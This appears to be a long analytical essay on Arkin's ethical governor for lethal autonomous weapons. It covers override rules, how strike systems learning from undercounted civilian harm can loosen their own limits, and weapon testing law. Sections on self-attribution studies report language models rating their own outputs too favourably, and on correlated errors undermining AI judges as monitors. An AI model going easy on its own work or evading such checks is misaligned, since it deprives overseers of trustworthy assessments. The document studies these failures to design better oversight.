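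### The reply that the robot can only become less destructive

Arkin and his co-authors answer doubts about the parameters by pointing out that uncertain or inaccurate outcomes can only make the system less destructive. That is true of the weapons the robot carries. A smaller weapon also helps if the problem was the blast reaching neighbours. In the prototype's invented data, a Hellfire missile endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for a 500-pound guided bomb.

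A smaller weapon doesn't help much if the robot attacked the wrong target. A robot that mistakes a bakery for a command post will still kill the bakers with a chain gun. Since most of the cases McNeal studied began with a misidentified target, the adaptor's intermediate steps probably address the less common problem of an overly destructive weapon, and only the total ban works against both.

The adaptor also leaves the forecast unchanged. In Arkin and Ulam's example, the robot underestimates the harm in the first zone, loses the use of its bombs, and underestimates the harm again in the second. In an interview with Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin said the purpose was to make a robot less likely to fire again "under similar circumstances". The prototype instead restricts the robot in all circumstances. This is cruder, but it has the advantage that the robot can't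 misjudge which circumstances are similar.

### Who may lift the restrictions

In Arkin's design, a machine that restricts itself may not lift the restrictions. The total ban remains in force until people review the mission or an operator overrides the ban. An operator who does so must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, give more detailed rules for overriding the governor:

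| | To stop the weapon | To free the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | One operator | Two authorised people, ideally the operator and a superior |
| Before it takes effect | Nothing | The operator reads and acknowledges each rule the attack may break |
| Afterwards | No special review described | The system notifies higher authorities and lawyers, including international ones |

The asymmetry is sensible, since mistakenly stopping an attack usually leads to fewer civilian deaths than mistakenly firing. But in the proposed logic, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so the same signal can mean "stop" or "fire". If the governor withdrew permission just before an operator tried to stop an attack, the operator's signal could allow the attack. The two-person rule should prevent this, as long as the software applies it to the governor's latest decision. A separate stop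 command that could never enable a weapon would be safer.

Arkin and colleagues do not recommend freeing the weapon in this way and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". A system without this override could err only by failing to fire. This could be a serious military disadvantage, though, if the enemy disarmed a robot during a battle by inventing civilian deaths. A commander would then badly want an override, and a picture from Arkin and colleagues' demonstration shows an operator starting one.

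When Ubois raised the temptation to switch the limits off, Arkin replied that commanders can also order soldiers to do something unethical. He argued that if someone deliberately disabled a robot's legal limits, there should be a clear line of responsibility for the resulting war crime. He also told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. That message would help investigators, but lawyers would receive it only after the override, and it might not deter an operator under fire.

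Someone could also weaken the adaptor without an override. In the paper's example, a guilt threshold θ of 77 would reduce the result to 0.75 × (77 − 77) = 0, so the robot would keep all its weapons after killing two people it had not expected to kill. Because θ is set before the mission, reviewers who checked only overrides would find nothing unusual. They would also need to check the weights, limits and discounts, and compare them with those from earlier missions.

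Arkin's remaining reply is that some restraint is better than none. He and Ulam write that being "willing and able to throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than having no such mechanism. This is hard to dispute if the alternative is the same robot on the same mission without an adaptor, but less clear if, because of the adaptor, a commander sends the robot into a crowded street where they would otherwise have sent nobody.

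### What happened to the design

The design included a later review to examine why guilt had risen and possibly add prohibitions for future missions. For example, after the deaths in the first zone, reviewers might forbid bombs near occupied houses of a certain type. This review is the only part of the design that would apply lessons from one mission to the next, and Arkin and colleagues say it "remains to be implemented". The prototype could disarm one robot, but the next robot sent to the same street would start with the same rules and way of estimating harm.

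Under Arkin and Ulam's plan, the system could change its rules only between missions, and an operator would have to see an explanation of every change before sending the robot out again. Arkin told Weng that the team deliberately avoided machine learning in the field because a robot might start to generalise about whom it could target. A system that could also loosen its own limits would need much stronger safeguards than this one.

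The project ended around 2010. Arkin said in the same interview that the system "was not intended to be fielded", though others might use its core ideas. The Army's reaction seems to have been muted. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that after handing in such a project, "you never really know" whether the Pentagon will use it. There is still no public record of a weapon of this kind being fielded, or of the idea being tested in combat.

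Arkin's later work moved to healthcare. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he proposed extending the approach to compassion and empathy for robots that look after children or old people. His team rebuilt the governor and adaptor for a robot that watches conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and steps in when, for example, they start shouting at each other. They replaced the law of war with guidance from occupational therapy. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner studied how a robot could reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

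A running guilt score has reappeared in research on AI systems in general. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisory filter for groups of interacting machines, with a "mechanical guilt" signal that adds up how far their behaviour strays outside acceptable limits. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues present this running total as an advance on governors that judge one action at a time, although Arkin and Ulam's adaptor already kept one for a single robot. The new filter looks for an action close to the one the machine proposed and penalises violations in proportion to their severity. On a weapon, this would be weaker than Arkin's prohibitions, because the filter could accept a small violation if avoiding it required a large change of plan. The filter also needs to measure how badly each rule has been broken, so for civilian deaths it would depend on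 the same casualty reports as the adaptor.

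## Why learning from its own strike record can mislead a system

Arkin and Ulam's adaptor could only make a robot less destructive, but a system that can revise its harm forecasts up or down can become more dangerous. After a long run of strikes with no recorded harm, it lowers its forecasts, and a fixed limit on forecast harm then allows strikes in places it previously ruled out. No such weapon is publicly known, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, from research on prediction in policing, courts and medicine, and from air strikes that people planned.

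### A thousand strikes with ten recorded cases

If a system correctly forecasts a 10 percent chance of civilian harm for each of 1,000 strikes on workshops beside houses, about 100 of the strikes will harm civilians. At the 10 percent detection rate from the Afghan study, the record will include only about ten of those harmful strikes. A system that learns from this record will calculate a risk of about 1 percent and treat its correct forecasts as ten times too high.

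Suppose the commander lets the system strike without human approval when the forecast risk is 2 percent or less. In the first round, a person had to approve every strike on a workshop. After the update, the forecast for those strikes is 1 percent, so they no longer need approval. If the system has divided all its forecasts by ten, it can also strike on crowded streets without approval, because the forecast there has dropped to 2 percent, although the true risk is 20 percent. The table assumes that the second round has 1,000 strikes of each kind.

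| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average forecast risk | 10% | 1.5% |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful strikes in the record | 10 | 30 |
| Recorded rate of harm | 1% | 1.5% |
| True rate of harm | 10% | 15% |

In the second round, the recorded rate matches the forecast. A supervisor comparing the two would think the system perfectly calibrated, although 270 harmful strikes are missing from the record. The real result could well be worse, because many people on a crowded street are indoors. If assessments there detected only 5 percent of the harmful strikes, the recorded rate for those streets would be 1 percent, below the 2 percent forecast, and the system would lower its forecasts again.

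More strikes of the same kind make the system's estimate more precise but leave it ten times too low. With ten recorded cases in 1,000 strikes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. With 100 in 10,000, it narrows to 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

Statisticians call this the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. The larger one had a median sample of 25,000 people, not chosen at random, and an average error of 37 percent. The smaller one, a designed survey, had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14 percent.

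### Strikes that never happened

A strike record also contains no outcomes for targets that nobody struck. Researchers call this selective labels and usually cite a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Judges may also know things that are not in the file, so the defendants they release can be safer than the ones they detain, even if the two groups look the same on paper. Software trained on the released group will then be too optimistic about the detained group.

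A system's strike record can mislead it if a person has been rejecting strikes based on information the system lacks. Suppose an analyst rejects a strike whenever a local contact reports that relatives have moved in next door, but the software never receives those reports. Its record contains only the strikes the analyst allowed. If the system later replaces the analyst, it will also attack houses where relatives have moved in next door, because it can't tell them from the others.

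Learning from past outcomes is harder for strikes than for bail decisions. A court knows when a released defendant fails to appear, but an armed force can miss most of the harm even from strikes it carries out, and it has no outcomes for strikes it rejects. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for skewed samples often fail when outcomes are missing for rejected cases, even if the data include every relevant factor. These corrections typically give more weight to under-represented cases, but if analysts rejected every strike near a school, the data contain no outcomes from such strikes to weight.

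### Forecasts that shape the next round of data

Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that forecasts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They studied what happens if a forecaster keeps retraining on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the smallest average error on D(θₜ)

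Here θₜ is the model in round t, and D(θₜ) is the data that result from using it. A model is stable if further retraining doesn't change it. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

Their assumptions fit strikes badly. One is that the same model always produces the same data, but in a war residents flee and fighters move. Another is that a small change to the model changes the data only slightly, but a limit on forecast harm is a sharp cutoff, so lowering a forecast from 2.1 to 1.9 percent could allow hundreds of new strikes at once. Even a model that settles may be inaccurate if the data miss most of the harm. The system in the example settled after one update, with forecasts ten times too low. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann,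 Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar worst case, in which the observed sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population contradicts them.

Predictive policing shows how such a loop can run away. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled one officer and two districts with an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

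Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but the model sent every patrol there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. With equal weight on both kinds of data, their formula gives the busier district about 60 percent of the patrols.

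Only some of the model's assumptions carry over to strikes:

| Assumption in the policing model | Does it hold for strikes? |
|---|---|
| Patrols produce data only about the places they visit | Mostly, since a force gets outcomes only from its own strikes |
| An officer on patrol finds crime at the true rate | No, since video misses much of the harm indoors |
| Finding an incident brings more patrols | No, since finding harm should bring fewer strikes |
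| Residents' reports match the true rate | Often not, since witnesses flee and phone networks fail |
| The true rates stay the same | No, since people move during a war |

In the third row, the feedback works in the opposite direction. If the assessments detected all harm, a dangerous street would soon have a bad record and the system would avoid it. With poor detection, strikes move to the places where harm is hardest to see. Suppose 10 percent of strikes harm civilians in both farmland and a town, but the assessments detect 20 percent of these cases in the farmland and 5 percent in the town. The recorded rates will be 2 percent and 0.5 percent, so the system will rate the town as four times safer and shift its strikes there.

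### One mistake that passes both checks

At Deh Bala, the assessment repeated the mistake that had led to the strike. The same thing happened when the coalition bombed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul, where people also made the decisions. In their interview with Airwars, Khan and Gopal called that strike the "best case scenario" because the coalition had weeks to plan and had filmed the house with drones. The coalition mistook the house for an Islamic State headquarters, partly because the drone footage showed no women or children, but many women rarely left home under Islamic State. The coalition then published its video of the strike as an attack on a car bomb factory. The video showed bombs hitting the intended building, so watching it again would not have revealed the error.

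Strike investigations are not always independent. Consistent Life's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), which summarises the New York Times investigation of Pentagon records, notes that the unit behind an airstrike often ended up investigating it. A later review can still catch mistakes. In one case that The New York Times (2021) found in the files, a military review established that what had been taken for an object was a child, who died in the strike.

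If the same model picks the targets and judges the results, better cameras can correct only some of the errors in its strike record. Suppose misidentified targets caused 70 of 100 harmful strikes, the share McNeal found. The model will classify those victims as fighters again, so the record will show at most 30 of the strikes as harmful, even with perfect video. Comparing fifty weapons that run the same software wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would all make the same mistake.

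### Whether AI models go easy on their own work

A language model that recommends a strike and then writes the assessment might also judge its own recommendation too favorably. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models for this by comparing how a model rated an action in a fresh conversation with how it rated the same action after producing it. In a test on software fixes, the models' ability to separate good fixes from bad ones fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the fixes were their own, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions if it had written the code itself.

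Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the code was part of the model's own earlier output, and reviewing it in a fresh conversation mostly avoided the bias. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the score stayed at 0.99 when the model reviewed another model's code in the same format.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias in newer models. Eight models answered 620 medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places and by 1.22 on average. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the results don't show which rankings were medically right.

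Some apparent favouritism may be uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that judge models had answered wrongly and replaced each judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges often voted for that answer too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, though some bias remained. A weapon's damage assessor that can't recognise a wrong answer to a hard question would still miss many of the same deaths as one that favours itself, and a different model that finds the question equally hard may do no better.

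Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that it did, and Khullar and colleagues saw no consistent effect on the bias they measured.

All these tests used language models and written material, so the results apply most directly to a decision-support system in which one language model both recommends targets and drafts assessments. An image classifier that compares two photographs has no earlier conversation to bias it, though it can still repeat its own errors. No comparable test on strike footage appears to be public.

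### Checking a random sample on the ground

The most reliable correction is to visit a random sample of the strike sites. If investigators establish what happened at 100 of the 1,000 strikes, they should find about ten that harmed civilians, whereas the system's learned rate predicts one. If the true rate were 1 percent, fewer than one in ten million such samples would contain ten or more. Finding ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 17 percent, which is much wider than the interval from 10,000 unchecked strikes but contains the true rate of about 10 percent. Comparing the ten cases with the original record, which would contain only about one of them, would also give a rough estimate of the detection rate.

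The sample of strikes must include those that nobody complained about and cases that assessors dismissed. The New York Times visited the sites of selected dismissed and accepted cases and found hundreds of uncounted deaths.

Site visits are slow and sometimes impossible. Khan and Gopal's investigation took 18 months. Suppose investigators can reach only 70 of the 100 sites and find harm at seven. The rate in the full sample of 100 is then between 7 percent, if none of the other 30 strikes harmed anyone, and 37 percent, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is seven times the system's estimate.

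Working out such a range means treating unobserved outcomes as unknown. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that researchers often fill them in using rules of thumb instead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure only under two assumptions, both of which strikes can easily violate. The first is that, among otherwise similar cases, whether an outcome is observed doesn't depend on the outcome itself. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

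Without site visits, the system has ten confirmed harmful strikes and 990 with unknown outcomes, so the true rate of harmful strikes could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. A rule that loosened the limits only if the top of this range was low would never loosen them. This might frustrate commanders, but such a record doesn't justify looser limits.

### Correcting for missed cases

If the detection rate is known, the correction is simple:

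True rate = recorded rate ÷ detection rate = 1% ÷ 10% = 10%

This correction is easy to make, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of the detection rate. The small Afghan study is compatible with detection rates from about 1 to 30 percent, so the corrected figure could be from about 3 to 100 percent.

A single detection rate can also mislead when some harm is easier to see than other harm. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the same problem in medicine, where whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their money and the severity of their symptoms. In the next table, the 1,000 strikes are divided equally between open ground and houses:

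| | Open ground | Houses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful strikes | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful strikes in the record | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Estimate using 10% for both | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The corrected total is right, but the system would rate houses as safer than open ground even though they are four times as dangerous. Avoiding this error requires a separate detection rate for each kind of place, which means more site visits.

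Ensign and colleagues' remedy for policing has a similar limit. They discard crime reports from patrols in proportion to how often police visit a district, which stopped the runaway effect in their simulations. This method corrects for looking too often in one place, but it doesn't recover what a camera misses because it can't see through a roof.

### Using a separate assessor

A second model would not be assessing its own work, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI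 Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.

Adding more assessors doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which a majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went against the correct answer. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for making judgements.

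These were also text tasks, but image models trained on similar pictures could share errors in the same way. A different source of evidence, such as hospital admissions, is therefore probably more useful than another model watching the same video. It also takes more work, because somebody has to collect the admissions lists and match them to strikes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers, which for strikes again means ground truth.

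### Freezing the model during operations

If the model in the example had been frozen, it would not have updated after the first round, and its forecast for workshops would have stayed at 10 percent, which was correct. But a frozen model also cannot correct its errors. If displaced families move into a district, it will keep using the old occupancy figures, however many deaths people report. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that autonomous systems may perform differently in the field than in testing, and that some of their failures are impossible to anticipate.

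One compromise would keep Arkin and Ulam's rule that the system may tighten its own limits but only people may loosen them. They would do so between operations, using results from randomly chosen sites, and retest the system before using it again. The system could then not gain more freedom to strike merely because nobody had looked for the dead. However, it might miss some targets it could have struck safely, and an enemy could still restrict it by inventing casualties.

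## Testing whether the assessments can be trusted

Retesting a system before each operation helps only if the test would reveal a bad system. No armed force appears to have published a test of how well it detects civilian harm from its own strikes, whether people, software or a weapon does the assessing. But standard statistical methods can be used to estimate roughly what a convincing test would require.

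### What to measure

A reviewer needs a written statement of what the system is for that is specific enough to test, such as "Detects civilian casualties from single bombs on buildings in towns, within 24 hours, from drone video and hospital lists." A statement like "Supports battle damage assessment" is too vague, because no result would clearly count as a failure.

The test also needs reference cases, which are real strikes where investigators have established the actual collateral damage. The investigators should work without seeing the system's answers. They should also agree beforehand on how to count people whose status is in doubt, or they could decide those cases in the system's favour. The set should include strikes that caused no collateral damage, and the developers must not have trained the system on any of the cases.

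Reviewers could start with old cases, since the military already has video of many of them. They could give a new system the original images of the bombed school near Raqqa, and the system would fail if it reported no civilian harm. A good score on old cases is weaker evidence than a failure, because those cases include only harm that somebody discovered.

A single accuracy figure would be misleading. If one strike in ten harms civilians, a program that always reports "no harm" is right 90 percent of the time. The reviewer therefore needs separate scores for the share of harmful strikes the system misses and the share of harmless strikes it reports as harmful. Both are necessary because a program that always reports harm would miss nothing and be equally useless. If both rates are 5 percent, then in 1,000 strikes the system detects 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 45 false alarms, so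 about one alarm in three is false. That rate is tolerable if an alarm prompts a call to a hospital, but less so if it suspends use of the weapon. The reviewer should also ask how many strikes the system left unresolved, because it could avoid every mistake by never giving an answer.

Forecasts also need a calibration check. If the system gave each of 300 strikes a 2 percent chance of harming civilians, and investigators find 15 harmful strikes instead of about six, the forecasts are almost certainly too low. Nobody has published this comparison for human estimates either. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a system that gave every strike the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish an empty field from an apartment house.

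### How many strikes a test needs

Suppose a reviewer wants to show that a system misses fewer than 5 percent of harmful strikes. A system that misses exactly 5 percent has a 0.95 chance of detecting the harm in any one of them, and a 0.95ⁿ chance of detecting it in *n* independent strikes in a row. The reviewer wants a run so long that such a system would get through it less than 5 percent of the time:

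0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%, but 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

So the system must assess 59 independent harmful strikes without a miss. Harmless strikes don't count towards the 59, but investigators can't tell which strikes were harmless without investigating them all. If one strike in ten harms civilians, they must establish what happened at about 590 sites.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Harmful strikes needed, with no misses | Strikes to investigate if one in ten is harmful |
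|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 50% | 5 | 50 |
| Misses fewer than 20% | 14 | 140 |
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 290 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 590 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 2,990 |

That is almost six times as many sites as the journalists Khan and Gopal covered in 18 months. An armed force could send far more people, but it would still need access to every site or to witnesses from it.

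The 59-strike test also often fails good systems. A system that misses only 1 percent of harmful strikes has a 55 percent chance of passing. If the reviewer allows one miss, the test needs 93 harmful strikes, and that system's chance of passing rises to 76 percent. The reviewer has to choose the rule before seeing any results, because otherwise a developer whose system misses one strike in the shorter test could ask for the longer one.

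Exposing a bad system takes far fewer investigations. An assessor with the 10 percent detection rate from the Afghan study would have only a 1 percent chance of detecting the harm in two harmful strikes in a row. One that misses the harm in half of such strikes would have a 97 percent chance of missing it at least once in the first five. An armed force that lacks the resources for 590 investigations could still carry out 50, which would probably expose a system that misses half.

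Passing once doesn't qualify a system for every setting. Suppose it detects the harm in all 59 strikes, distributed as follows:

| Setting | Harmful strikes in the test | Miss rate it could still have, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, by day | 50 | Up to 6% |
| Dense housing, by day | 5 | Up to 45% |
| Night | 3 | Up to 63% |
| Smoke | 1 | Up to 95% |
| All settings together | 59 | Up to 5% |

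The bottom row applies if the future mix of strikes is like the one in the test. A commander who sends the weapon into a dense city can rely only on the second row. Testing all four settings to the 5 percent standard would take 236 harmful strikes, which means about 2,360 investigations if one investigated strike in ten is harmful. Limits on where and when a weapon may operate, such as those the Red Cross has proposed, would reduce the number of settings to test.

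### What simulations and test ranges leave out

A simulation can supply any number of strikes with perfect ground truth, because its programmers decide who is in each house. But it can only test for situations the programmers think to include, and the people who planned and reviewed the real strike near Raqqa did not think of the displaced families in the school. On a test range with real walls, smoke and bombs, engineers can learn whether a camera detects a dummy lying in a courtyard at night. But a range doesn't reproduce what people do after a strike, such as neighbours carrying the injured away before the second drone arrives, or a hospital admitting a girl from across the alley.

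CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* urges American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in their own training and exercises. It warns that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Exercises are a sensible way to learn how a system behaves and where it fails. But because nobody should die in an exercise, they can't measure how often the system misses real deaths.

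Simulations and test ranges provide stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. If the software overlooks dummies in an open field, reviewers can reject it without investigating 590 real strikes. Detecting all of them would show only that it can do so in an open field. Like the damage models tested on BRIGHT, the software could do much worse in a real city that differs from the simulated one.

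Testing the assessments requires real strikes, but nobody should field the weapon before they have been tested. One solution is to run the assessment system alongside strikes that people plan and approve. It records a forecast and an assessment for each strike, nobody acts on them, and investigators later compare them with what happened. The results would apply only to the kinds of strikes that people approve, since the weapon might choose other kinds on its own.

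### Errors that every copy shares

The figure of 59 assumes that each strike is a separate trial, like a fresh roll of the dice. Strikes in the same neighbourhood on the same night share the weather, the building style and often the investigators. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this:

Effective number of strikes = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of harmful strikes, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* is how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 60 harmful strikes, ten in each of six neighbourhoods, and *ρ* is 0.3. They provide as much information as 60 ÷ 3.7, or about 16, independent strikes. If the weapon detected the harm in all 60, that would show only that its miss rate is below roughly 17 percent.

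Shared software makes this worse. A model that mistakes dust-covered bodies for rubble may pass if all the test strikes take place in the rainy season. In the dry season, all 500 weapons in a fleet that runs the model will miss the same kind of victim. Testing 59 of the weapons once each doesn't help, because they all run the same model. Human analysts also share training and bad habits, but one analyst's exhaustion doesn't impair the judgment of the others.

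If a test leaves out a condition entirely, no formula can correct for it. A reviewer can only include cases from many places, seasons and building types, and ask which conditions the test left out.

### What the law and the Pentagon require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no test method or pass mark for this review, and states need not publish the result. A lawyer reviewing an ordinary bomb can work from its measured accuracy and blast. If a weapon uses its own harm estimates to decide whether a strike is acceptable, the lawyer would need the miss rates and calibration results, because whether the weapon can be used lawfully depends on them. A separate program that only assesses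 damage might escape review, because lawyers could disagree over whether it is a means of warfare.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. The Pentagon's main rules on testing are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest available to the public.

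Under those rules, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify before development that the design accounts for risks to people and things other than the target, and before fielding that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects don't need this senior review, but they still need testing.

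The directive has no number comparable to the 59 strikes. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and the Pentagon leaves thresholds and standards to its research and testing officials. The directive also defines the failures to be minimised fairly narrowly. Collateral damage counts as an "unintended engagement" if it is unacceptable under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. When a weapon forecasts no casualties but kills two people, the strike may not count as a failure if the commander would have accepted two deaths, even though the forecast was wrong. The directive does not specifically require testing whether a weapon can count the civilians it has hurt.

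The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the section on testing. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must now report such waivers to the defence committees in Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in drone strikes. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through these reviews, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are in practice.

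Congress may make the rules more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, set testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and give a central role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

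The directive also leaves out decision-support systems, because it applies only to weapons. CSIS argues that software that can select targets and direct force without an operator should count as an autonomous weapon, and that the military should analyse its performance after missions. A House committee also wants the directive to cover mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Neither proposal would clearly cover a program that only assesses civilian harm after a strike, even if other software used its results to choose the next target.

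### When an updated system becomes a new weapon

Suppose the three officials approve a weapon, it learns from its own record for six months, and its forecasts of collateral damage fall enough for it to strike workshops beside houses without human approval. The airframe, the bomb and perhaps the computer code are the same, but the weapon can now attack places that were off limits when the officials approved it.

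One answer is to require a new review after every modification. A 2006 Red Cross guide to weapon reviews recommends roughly this, including for weapons that a state modifies after they have passed. The rule is clear and hard to evade, but a weapon that learns continuously would never finish its review, and strict enforcement could delay urgent repairs. For example, if engineers discovered that the software mistakes irrigation pipes for rockets, they might have to wait a year for permission to correct it.

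The Department of Defense takes a graduated approach:

| What changes after fielding | What the Pentagon requires |
|---|---|
| Software | Tests that critical safety features still work |
| A new or revised operating state | Extra tests of that state, as the testing office directs |
| The weapon, by a planned modification | A legal review |
| Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, substantially beyond the earlier approval | A new senior review before development and again before fielding |

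This lets small repairs go ahead quickly, but someone has to decide what "substantially" means. A program office that wants its weapon in the field has a reason to call each update minor. The comparison in the last row is with the version the officials approved, so ten small updates should count together. That works only if the office keeps the approved version and runs the comparison. The Pentagon also wants proof that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data, which makes frequent changes more likely.

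A third possibility is to approve the changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for AI medical devices. Once the agency approves a manufacturer's plan for making and testing future updates, the manufacturer can make them without a new application. A weapon's plan could allow updates that improve its recognition of damaged roofs, for example, but forbid any that increase the harm it may accept. Advance approval is harder for weapons because an armed force often doesn't know what happened in a house it struck, whereas hospitals can usually find out what happened to their patients.

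When a weapon with an assessment loop is updated, the most useful test compares the strikes that the old and new versions would allow. A reviewer can run both on the same thousand scenes and list every strike that only the new version permits. If the list is empty and the new version doesn't choose more dangerous weapons or aim points, ordinary retesting is probably enough. If the list includes strikes on crowded streets, the reviewer should treat the update as a new weapon, regardless of how much the code changed. The reviewer should also keep some scenes secret from the developers, who could otherwise tune each update to pass.

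### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven's arrival

Without published tests, outsiders can only compare civilian harm before and after a force adopts AI. The journalist Namir Shabibi did this for American strikes in Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published with Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026. Shabibi (2026) found that civilian deaths increased after Project Maven arrived, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These findings concern AI used for decision support, since people still chose the targets.

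Shabibi's dividing line is December 2017, when Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Maven's models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which the official in charge of integrating the software recalls Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

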